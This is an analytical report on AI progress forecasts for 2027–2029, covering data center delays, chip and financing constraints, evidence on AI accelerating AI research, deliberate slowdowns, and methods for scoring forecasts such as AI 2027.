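Sites are already late because of power and construction problems. Sightline Climate estimated that up to half of the world's data center projects due in 2026 could be delayed, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (February 2026). As much as 11 gigawatts of that year's planned capacity showed no sign of construction, although building usually takes 12 to 18 months. SynMax, which monitors construction by satellite, expected the US to add 14 to 16 of the 21 gigawatts scheduled for 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* also relies on SynMax's data, so it doesn't independently confirm this. The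 companies involved denied being behind schedule.

SemiAnalysis disputes the claim that half of US data centers are late. It found that one Oracle site had slipped to 2029, but most of the cloud company CoreWeave's sites were on time, which led SemiAnalysis to predict correctly that CoreWeave would forecast 1.7 gigawatts for the end of 2026. By SynMax's numbers, between a quarter and a third of the year's capacity would be late, which is compatible with SemiAnalysis's objection. A frontier training run depends less on the average than on whether one or two very large sites are ready.

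Developers can avoid the long wait for a grid connection by generating their own electricity. The Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) found that the largest projects proposed in the first half of 2026 still planned to run entirely off the grid. A site in Shackelford County, Texas, that OpenAI plans to use will have its own gas-fired power system. Epoch AI expects the site to reach two gigawatts and 4.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, but none of it was running when Epoch AI last assessed it.

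Enough chips should exist for a run of Hyperion's size. If sales kept growing at the rate they have since 2024, the world bought about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, nine times as many as Hyperion needs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped two million H100-equivalents in the third quarter, twice as many as in the previous quarter.

The supply of chips could become a tighter limit later. OpenAI's computing power has roughly quadrupled each year while the world's total has tripled, and Anthropic's has probably grown even faster. The two companies had 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, a 20 percent share doubles in two and a half years at these rates and reaches 80 percent within five. After that, the companies can grow only as fast as the chip industry. Dean expects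 growth in the number of chips to slow from 1.65-fold a year to about 1.25-fold after 2027, when factories that make the silicon wafers become the bottleneck.

Money was not an immediate obstacle in 2026. *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026) put capital spending by the 14 largest publicly owned data center operators at close to $750 billion for 2026, up from a little less than $450 billion in 2025. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, Hyperion's 1,676 megawatts would cost about $74 billion, a tenth of the 2026 total. In the conservative scenario of Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), spending on hardware for the largest training cluster levels off at $30 billion by 2030. The hardware at Colossus 2 had probably cost more than that by November 2026, although several companies share it.

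The AI companies have also made large spending commitments. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent the older Colossus 1 site and part of Colossus 2, and spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. Landlords and lenders may rely on such contracts when they fund construction, so if one AI company's revenue falls short, other companies' construction could suffer too.

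Epoch AI's *AI data centers* summarizes two 2026 studies of financing. One concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The other found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. To build more after that, the companies as a group would have to borrow, raise money from investors or use savings.

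The problem is harder to avoid in 2028 and 2029. Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, fourfold yearly growth in their computing power would require total AI spending to more than double each year, even as chips improve. If spending were perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to exceed $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. If spending stayed flat, companies would still add better chips every year, so the largest runs could keep growing, but not fivefold a year.

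## What could bring the dates forward or push them back

Slower growth in computing power would matter less if developers found better training methods faster. AI already does part of that research, but forecasters disagree about how much it helps and whether its contributions compound.

### How AI can speed up its own improvement

As models improve, they take over more of the work of programmers and researchers, who then run more experiments, find better training methods and build an even more helpful model. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks how much extra research labor a better model provides, how much that labor achieves if the company has no more chips for experiments, and how much the models improve as a result. If any of these amounts is small, progress may not accelerate. For example, if agents write the code for an experiment in a minute but the company has chips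 for only ten experiments a week, it still gets results from only ten a week.

Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Suppose a company takes 12 months to develop a model, each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last one did, and each improvement takes 1.2 times as much work as the one before. The next three models would take 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months. If each improvement took 1.6 times as much work instead, the models would take 12.8, 13.7 and 14.6 months, so progress would slow even though AI helped more each time.

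### From coding uplift to a date

The simple model in which the AI Futures Project extrapolates coding uplift leaves most of this out. The group calls its target, AI that can replace a leading company's programmers, Automated Coder. As a formula, the model is

date = now + doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

An uplift of 1x means AI makes no difference, so uplift minus one measures how much AI helps. The table starts with Daniel Kokotajlo's values from August 2026, which give 21 months, and then changes one value at a time.

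| Uplift in August 2026 | Uplift needed | Doubling time | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x (Kokotajlo) | 20x | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2x | 20x | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2x | 20x | 7 months | February 2029 |
| 4x | 20x | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 1.2x | 20x | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04x | 20x | 5 months | April 2030 |
| 2x | 32x | 5 months | September 2028 |

Most of these values come from the group's own discussion. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff put their coding uplift at 4x on average, up from 1.25x seven months earlier. Uplift minus one therefore grew twelvefold, doubling every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the newest model at the time, Claude Mythos, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Staff may well exaggerate how much AI helps them, but this doesn't affect the doubling time if they always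 overstate uplift minus one by the same factor. Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. The 1.04x and 1.2x come from a METR trial, and 32x is the median target in the group's full model.

The full AI Futures Model also lets the growth rate change as AI speeds up research and as the supply of chips and researchers grows. The model can define the level of ability needed for Automated Coder by uplift, time horizon or revenue. Its developers prefer uplift because they are less unsure of the uplift the milestone requires than of the time horizon or revenue.

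The time-horizon forecast depends heavily on judgment. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. New measurements led him to shorten the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the 80 percent horizon he thought sufficient from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At four months per doubling, this second change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The group isn't sure that any finite horizon would be enough.

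The revenue version relies on a past pattern in which the leading company's annualized revenue rose tenfold for every 15 points gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The modelers then guess a company's revenue when it reaches the milestone. They expected revenue to grow five- to sevenfold a year, slightly faster than Anthropic's pace in the third quarter. Revenue is only a rough measure of ability because it also depends on prices and on how many chips a company reserves for customers.

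Kokotajlo was struck that all three versions gave him nearly the same date. He had guessed the inputs before calculating the results, but his view of AI progress shaped all the guesses, so their agreement is weaker support than three independent estimates would be. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR built a simpler, eight-parameter model based on the AI Futures Model. According to METR's *Notes*, it predicted 99 percent automation of AI research and development in about 2032.

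*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then was lower. Most of the evidence from 2026 is about the size of that speedup.

### Trials with programmers

In the best-known trial, programmers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 246 tasks to 16 developers, who had worked on the projects for five years on average. The researchers randomly decided whether a developer could use AI on each task.

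The METR uplift study tested tools that are now nearly two years old, and even then its result was a shaky basis for general claims. A reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, estimated what repeated trials would find if their results varied as much as those of medical and economic trials do. The plausible range ran from tasks taking 55 percent less time with AI to 193 percent more, and the probability of a slowdown was 66 to 79 percent.

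METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI (a 1.22x uplift) and the new ones took 4 percent less (1.04x). Both confidence intervals include zero effect. METR believes the true uplift was higher, because AI had become so useful that developers avoided the trial. Some refused to do half their work without it, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't measure working time reliably when developers ran several agents at once.

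Surveys and counts of code avoid the problem but have other weaknesses. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, 349 technical workers reported that AI raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4x to 2x, but METR warned that the true effect might be smaller. METR (2026) considered the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report little evidence because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but adds that this "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa calculated from the same figure that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents gave Anthropic's researchers an uplift of more than 2x.

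In November 2026, METR tried a study design in which nobody has to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had eight hours to speed up the same program for refining a model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8x. Developers can't hold back tasks in this design, but the result compares two models and doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI. The pilot also used only one task, with a result that a program can measure, which is the kind of work AI does best.

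*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, estimated that in October the company's agents completed on their own 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. That puts the 50 percent horizon on OpenAI's own work at roughly three hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks. Completion rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and they probably chose harder ones as the agents improved, in which case the real progress was larger than the rise from March to October suggests.

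### METR's assessment of Anthropic

These studies all measure how much AI helps with particular tasks, but METR has also tried to measure whether a whole company is progressing faster. A METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment.

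The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and includes unreleased models. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

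METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and it tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. Outsiders can't check that guess. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

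*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, offers a different explanation for Anthropic's faster progress since late 2025. Anthropic may have got a one-time benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering, and nobody credited coding agents, which were still poor. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their progress also roughly doubled in speed.

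A one-time benefit fits the public data at least as well as METR's explanation, and METR itself thinks that factors other than AI played a larger part in late 2025. METR's 80 percent figure refers to the acceleration in autumn 2026, and most of the evidence for that is not public. If the benefit was one-time, Anthropic's progress in 2027 should continue in a straight line at the new speed, whereas growing help from AI should make the line steeper.

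Many specialists had expected a much smaller speedup. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI that keeps improving itself.) Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven progress at twice the earlier rate, and the company wrote in a securities filing that it might meet the threshold imminently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that models from July had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

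### Why doubled progress implies a larger uplift

To double the pace of progress, AI must speed up researchers by much more than 2x. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that this is because better methods are only one source of progress, and growth in training compute is another. If the two contributed equally before and compute keeps growing at the same rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total, because (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2. If methods contributed two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

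Finding better methods in turn takes both labor and chips for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that

research speed = √(labor × experiments)

With the same chips, doubling research speed takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises the required uplift further. Cotra's rough estimate is 10x, close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff informally reported. A 10x uplift is equivalent to each researcher thinking, talking and typing ten times as fast, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers.

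An uplift of 10x looks high given METR's pilot. If Fable 5 is 1.8 times as helpful as Opus 4.6, it could give an uplift of 10x only if Opus 4.6 had already given about 5.5x. That is well above Kokotajlo's estimate of 2x from August, six months after the release of Opus 4.6. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered it very unlikely that Anthropic had even a 4x uplift of this kind in the spring. Anthropic's staff use stronger unreleased models, and one programming task may not be typical. But if the uplift is only 3x or 4x, Cotra's reasoning implies that AI contributes less to the acceleration than METR guessed.

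### The forecasts after November

The AI Futures Project considered the METR assessment its strongest evidence. If AI causes 80 percent of the increase in the pace of progress from 1 to 1.9, it makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that can replace a company's human researchers, a later milestone than Automated Coder, was the end of 2028. By November, all the forecasters expected it in 2027.

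| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7x speedup by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's research judgment, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in software uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research work that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

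The February 2027 date deserves the least weight. In August the model gave a speedup that large a very low probability, so the forecasters kept only its most extreme simulations. A model that was this wrong may also have other faults. When the forecasters also required the simulations to show a 1.2x speedup in May 2026, the date moved later.

The other rows aren't independent confirmation, because they rely heavily on one company's data. For example, Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Many curves can fit six months of such data, and the last tenth of the work may be much harder to automate than the first quarter.

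Davidson draws a more limited conclusion than the AI Futures Project. He now expects AI to fully automate AI research sooner, because it is better at research than he had realized. But he has become only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating, since a shortage of computing power for experiments could still stop the acceleration.

### AI that conducts the training run

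The same research would let AI take over training runs. In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives at least a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. He doesn't expect this in 2026, but thinks that within a year or two an AI could train its successor from start to finish, at least for a model well below the frontier.

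Clark's case rests on how quickly AI has improved at the tasks that make up AI research. On a benchmark for reproducing the results of research papers from their code, the best AI score rose from 21.5 percent in September 2024 to 95.5 percent in December 2025. In a test of making a small training program faster, Claude Opus 4 achieved a 2.9-fold speedup in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A human researcher is expected to need four to eight hours for a fourfold speedup. AI did less well at refining a small model for a given purpose, with the best agents scoring 25 to 28 percent, compared with 51 percent for versions made by professional teams.

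Clark concedes that AI can't yet invent radically new ideas, but argues that AI research seldom needs them because it mostly consists of making a system larger, finding out what breaks and fixing it. This is a good argument about running a training job, but it is weaker when applied to deciding what to train. When Owen and Bye asked agents to invent a training technique, the agents achieved only 15 percent of the improvement that human researchers had reported in their paper.

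In a September 2026 post, *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The 79 percent success rate at monitoring training runs is still far too low for an unattended run. If a run needed five such tasks and success at each were independent, an agent would complete all five only 31 percent of the time. A failure may not ruin a run, since engineers save copies of a model during training and can return to one. But a frontier run costs so much that a developer would probably keep people in charge for some time after AI could do the job alone. Clark's forecast is about what an AI could do, so it might come true without any company letting AI conduct its largest run.

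### If computing power grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which the chips, and not the researchers, limit progress. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Researchers improve the methods by running experiments, and each improvement takes more experimental computing than the last. To keep improving methods at a steady rate, a company then needs steady growth in its computing, so both sources of progress depend on chips:

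growth of the time horizon = constant × growth of computing power

If computing grows half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast. OpenAI's plans at the time implied that computing would grow more slowly from about 2028. Under those plans, the model's forecast date for a one-month horizon at 50 percent success moves from 2029 to 2033. At 80 percent success, the delay is seven years.

The model predicts that among AI models trained by the same method, the horizon rises with training compute along a straight line on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues found roughly straight lines for the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, although the lines flattened slightly at the top. This modestly supports the prediction but doesn't test the assumption that labor makes no difference to research. METR's assessment contradicts that assumption if Anthropic accelerated because of AI labor rather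 than faster growth in computing. In a version of the model that includes labor, slower growth in computing has a smaller effect if labor keeps growing quickly.

The dates also need updating, because the horizon has grown much faster than the seven-month doubling behind the original forecast. If it keeps doubling every 3.6 months until the start of 2028 and every 7.2 months after that, it would still reach a work-month in July 2027, before the slowdown. The slowdown would delay a work-year from August 2028 to March 2029, and ten work-years from July 2029 to March 2031. Slower growth in computing therefore threatens forecasts for 2029 much more than those for 2027.

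### Data, judgment and human review

Developers may also run short of good training data. The AI Futures Model assumes data improve in step with training methods. Lifland thinks modeling data separately would push the dates back a little, mainly if AI-generated data turned out to be a poor substitute. Tasks that a program can check partly make up for the shortage, but they help much more with code than with product design.

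Weak judgment could limit research in the same way. An agent that chooses poor experiments wastes chips, however fast it writes the code. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at choosing promising research directions, which is some evidence of improvement. But those tasks had checkable answers, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful.

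Human review can take up the time that AI saves. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarizes an Ars Technica report on a study in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people couldn't review it fast enough. If coding takes 40 percent of a project's time and agents make it ten times as fast, the project still takes 64 percent as long as before, a speedup of 1.6x. Even instant coding would raise the speedup only to 1.7x. Companies can skip some of the review, but this is risky. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests on a popular benchmark.

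### Deliberate slowing

Companies and governments can also decide to slow down. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

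The effect is probably so much smaller than six weeks because Anthropic keeps finding better methods during the delay and can use them when training starts, and its competitors don't have to wait. A delay that interrupted the feedback loop would have a larger effect. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities. Amodei also proposed a law under which a much stronger model could not help build the next one for perhaps 60 to 90 days. If a company produced such a model every six months, its researchers would have to use the older one for a third to a half of the time.

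The proposal is not law, and Amodei opposes a general pause. But the AI Futures Project's dates assume no substantial slowdown, so anyone who expects such rules has reason to expect later dates.

### Why an expert panel says 2050

For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on past questions) when AI would reach a broader milestone, beating professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Dropping that assumption could make the medians later, but not earlier.

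Part of the gap comes from the word "every", which makes the date depend on the last occupation rather than the typical one. Suppose there are 400 such occupations, AI beats the professionals in half of them by 2030, and the number left halves every two and a half years. AI would then reach the last one around 2049. A forecaster could expect AI to write nearly all business software by 2028 and still give the panel's answer, because the work of psychotherapists, judges and diplomats is hard to score and there is little data on it.

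Differences in wording can't fully explain the gap between the panel's forecast and the AI Futures Project's. The AI Futures Project gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all mental tasks before 2028, which is nearly the same milestone as the panel's but two decades earlier. The two groups disagree about whether AI research will speed itself up and whether the gains will carry over to work without clear answers. The panel also answered in April and May 2026, six months before METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Kokotajlo had not seen that assessment in August either, and his median for the AI researcher milestone was then more than a year later than it was in November.

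## How the forecasts are scored

Forecasts for 2027 to 2029 can be checked much sooner than a median forecast of 2050. People have already graded many earlier forecasts about AI, and those grades help in judging how far to trust the dates. But the grades depend a good deal on how the forecasters worded their claims and who graded them.

### What makes a forecast testable

A testable forecast needs a quantity, a date, a source and a resolution criterion that covers unclear cases. "AI will transform business software by 2028" isn't testable because it has only a date. For each development, the table turns a vague claim into a yes-or-no question.

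| Vague claim | Question | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI will reach full scale in consumer apps by 2027 | Will OpenAI announce at least 1.5 billion weekly users, for all its products together, by December 31, 2027? | OpenAI's announcements |
| AI will soon build complete business software | On December 31, 2028, will at least 100 unrelated companies be paying for a product that has passed an outside security audit and for which AI wrote at least 95 percent of the code, tests and fixes? | The supplier's records and the auditor's report |
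| Developers will train frontier models across the country | By December 31, 2029, will a developer have finished a frontier training run in which sites at least 100 kilometers apart jointly updated one model, each doing at least a tenth of the computing? | The developer's technical report or Epoch AI's database |

A threshold should be set where the outcome is uncertain. OpenAI would pass 1.5 billion weekly users if it grew as fast as it plans, but the lowest adoption curve for ChatGPT stays just below that number. A question about agents that shop or book trips would be closer to what many people mean by "full scale", but it couldn't be answered from the companies' announced totals.

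The question about business software has more conditions because it is easier to technically satisfy without meeting its intent. Requiring unrelated customers rules out a supplier that sells to its own subsidiaries, and requiring an audit rules out a product no careful company would use. The question also needs judges, perhaps three people whom both sides accept in advance, since only the supplier knows how much of the code AI wrote.

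For the training question, a "frontier" run could be one that uses at least a tenth as much computing as the largest known run at the time. A fixed threshold would become outdated. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have been a record in 2026, but if the record grew fivefold a year, the record at the end of 2029 would be about 125 times as high. Because Google has gone three years without saying where it trained Gemini Ultra, the judges should also accept evidence that comes out later, say until the end of 2030.

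A forecast gets no score if its condition fails. The AI Futures Project's condition, for example, is that there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. Forecasters would have to define such a slowdown beforehand. Otherwise, they could excuse a miss by pointing to a delay as short as Anthropic's six-week one.

Redwood Research gives Anthropic some credit for predicting powerful AI by early 2027 at all, but wishes the company had also made intermediate predictions. With a threshold for every half-year, outsiders could have seen well before the deadline whether the forecast was on course.

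### The Brier score and calibration

The usual score for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An 80 percent forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25 every time.

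Because the difference is squared, forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who correctly believes an event is 80 percent likely, and reports 80 percent, can expect an average score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Exaggerating to 95 percent would lower the score to almost zero when the event happens but raise it to 0.90 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.18.

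Forecasters are well calibrated if, over many forecasts, events happen about as often as predicted, so that those given an 80 percent chance happen about 80 percent of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If 30 percent of all questions resolve as yes, a person who answers "30 percent" to every one is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a likely event from an unlikely one. This shows in their average Brier score of 0.21, which is not much better than the 0.25 they would get by answering "50 percent" every time.

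Groups of forecasters are often well calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as their forecasts predict. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that this generally held across about one million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms, but that the forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

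Such records are only modest evidence about forecasts of AI in 2027 to 2029. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that on ForecastBench, a running comparison of human and AI forecasters, only a fraction of the questions have resolved, mostly those with the shortest deadlines. Errors in AI forecasts also tend to be related. If models improve faster than expected for a year, 20 forecasts about benchmarks may all miss in the same direction, and a grader learns much less from them than from 20 unrelated mistakes.

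Expertise has not reliably made forecasts more accurate. In the largest tournament on existential risks, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate on short-run questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat simple algorithms.

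### The pace of *AI 2027*

A scenario gives dates and amounts without probabilities, so it has no Brier score. The AI Futures Project instead grades *AI 2027* with a pace multiplier, the speed of actual progress divided by the speed the scenario predicted. A multiplier of 0.5x means events take twice as long as predicted.

For example, an early outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), concluded that everything the scenario predicted for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September, and called progress "roughly one month behind". The scenario came out at the beginning of April, so five months of predicted progress had taken six, or 83 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, an event predicted for the end of 2027 would happen more than six months late.

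In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and estimated that overall progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Results differed widely by category.

| Category | Prediction for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real programs, by mid-2025 | 74.5 percent |
| Time horizon | Growth along the group's forecast curve | 1.04x the pace of a central curve, or 0.66x that of the curve it first published |
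| Revenue | $18 billion a year for the leading company | About $20 billion |
| Valuation | $500 billion in June | $500 billion in October |
| Uplift in AI research | Noticeable by the end of the year | Well behind |
| Computing | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest training run |

The two results for time horizons differ because the curve on the AI Futures Project's original graph contained an error. If the group had made the forecast with its newer model, the pace would have been between the two. The benchmark result also looks worse as a pace than as a score, because the best model started at 72 percent and gained only 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, about a fifth.

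The method of averaging affects the overall score as much as any single result does. The AI Futures Project averages the predictions within each category, then averages the categories, which gives 58 to 66 percent. Averaging the individual predictions gives higher figures, a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, because seven of the 15 were about computing, which was mostly on schedule. For example, if the seven computing predictions were exactly on pace and the eight others, two in each of four categories, were at half pace, the average over predictions would be 73 percent and the average over categories would be 60 percent.

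The group prefers the lower figures because it is less uncertain about how much computing companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it. This preference is sensible for forecasting when AI will automate research. But the computing predictions are the most relevant to the forecast about training across several data centers, and an average that gives them little weight makes *AI 2027* look slower than it was.

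In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. Some of the increase came from changes in method, as the group dropped old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, and graded uplift from public and internal models separately. But revenue did move ahead of the scenario. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September, while *AI 2027* had the leading company at $38 billion that month.

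The scenario's largest error was expecting much more public attention to AI, though the group thinks it may have chosen a poor survey to measure this. The scenario also predicted that in mid-2026 China's government would merge the country's AI projects and make computing a priority, but the group has seen no sign of this. Its estimate of a gap of about six months between Chinese and American models was more accurate, since the Epoch Capabilities Index showed a gap of seven months.

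### From a pace to a date

To turn the pace into a date, the AI Futures Project stretches the scenario's calendar from its starting point:

new date = April 2025 + (scenario date − April 2025) ÷ pace

In *AI 2027*, AI automates programming at the beginning of 2027 and reaches superintelligence at the end of the year, 21 and 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, which moves the two events to late 2027 and mid-2029. The group then allowed for slower growth in computing and staff, which moved them to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

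The choice of average moves the start of that period by 11 months, from April 2028 at a pace of 58 percent to May 2027 at 84 percent. In August the group calculated that AI able to replace a company's programmers would arrive in mid-2027 at a pace of 75 percent and in early 2028 at 60 percent.

The formula assumes that the world will keep falling further behind the scenario. At 75 percent of the scenario's pace, the world was four months behind in August 2026. If progress matched the scenario from then on, every later event would be four months late. But if the pace stayed at 75 percent, an event due at the end of 2026 would be almost seven months late.

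A more serious problem is that the scenario's first two years mostly continue existing trends, while its third year depends on AI speeding up its own development. Good grades for 2025 and 2026 show that the scenario extrapolated revenue and computing fairly well, but they are much weaker evidence for the third-year forecast that made it famous.

The first evidence about that part came in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. That is 24 months of predicted change in 19 months, a pace of about 1.26x. In February, a similar category had been one of the slowest. If METR overestimated AI's share of the acceleration, the 1.26x figure is too high.

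### Self-grading and revised baselines

The AI Futures Project grades its own scenario and has an interest in a good result. However, its grade was harsher than the outside check from 2025, and it published its estimates in a spreadsheet so readers can recalculate them. Self-grading is still a problem when a prediction is vague. For example, its readers questioned whether the group could count its prediction that companies would update their models "frequently" as correct, since it had never defined the word.

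Even an honest revision to a baseline can distort a forecast's grade. In April 2025 the forecasters overestimated how much AI was already helping researchers (the "uplift"), because METR had not yet published the trial in which AI slowed programmers down. By the end of the year, their estimate of uplift was about the same as the one they had originally made for the start. Suppose a forecaster thinks uplift is 1.3x and expects 1.6x a year later, but the true figures turn out to be 1.05x and 1.3x. Measured from the original baseline, uplift did not rise, but measured from the corrected one, it rose by 0.25, or 83 percent of the 0.3 the forecaster expected.

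The AI Futures Project kept the original baseline and gave uplift a pace of about 17 percent, which it considers arguably too harsh. The low grade fairly reflects how far behind schedule AI was, but it is misleading about how fast AI was improving. A grader can avoid the ambiguity by publishing both numbers.

As another precaution, the annual State of AI Report (2026) never edits a prediction after publication and prints a justification with every grade. The report grades its own predictions, and it advises readers to be suspicious of partial successes. That warning matters because five of its ten predictions from 2025 received that grade.

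### How other forecasts did

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest asked 421 people to predict AI progress over the year ahead, and Epoch AI published the results. Most respondents had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, so the group was unusually optimistic.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
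|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing programs) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
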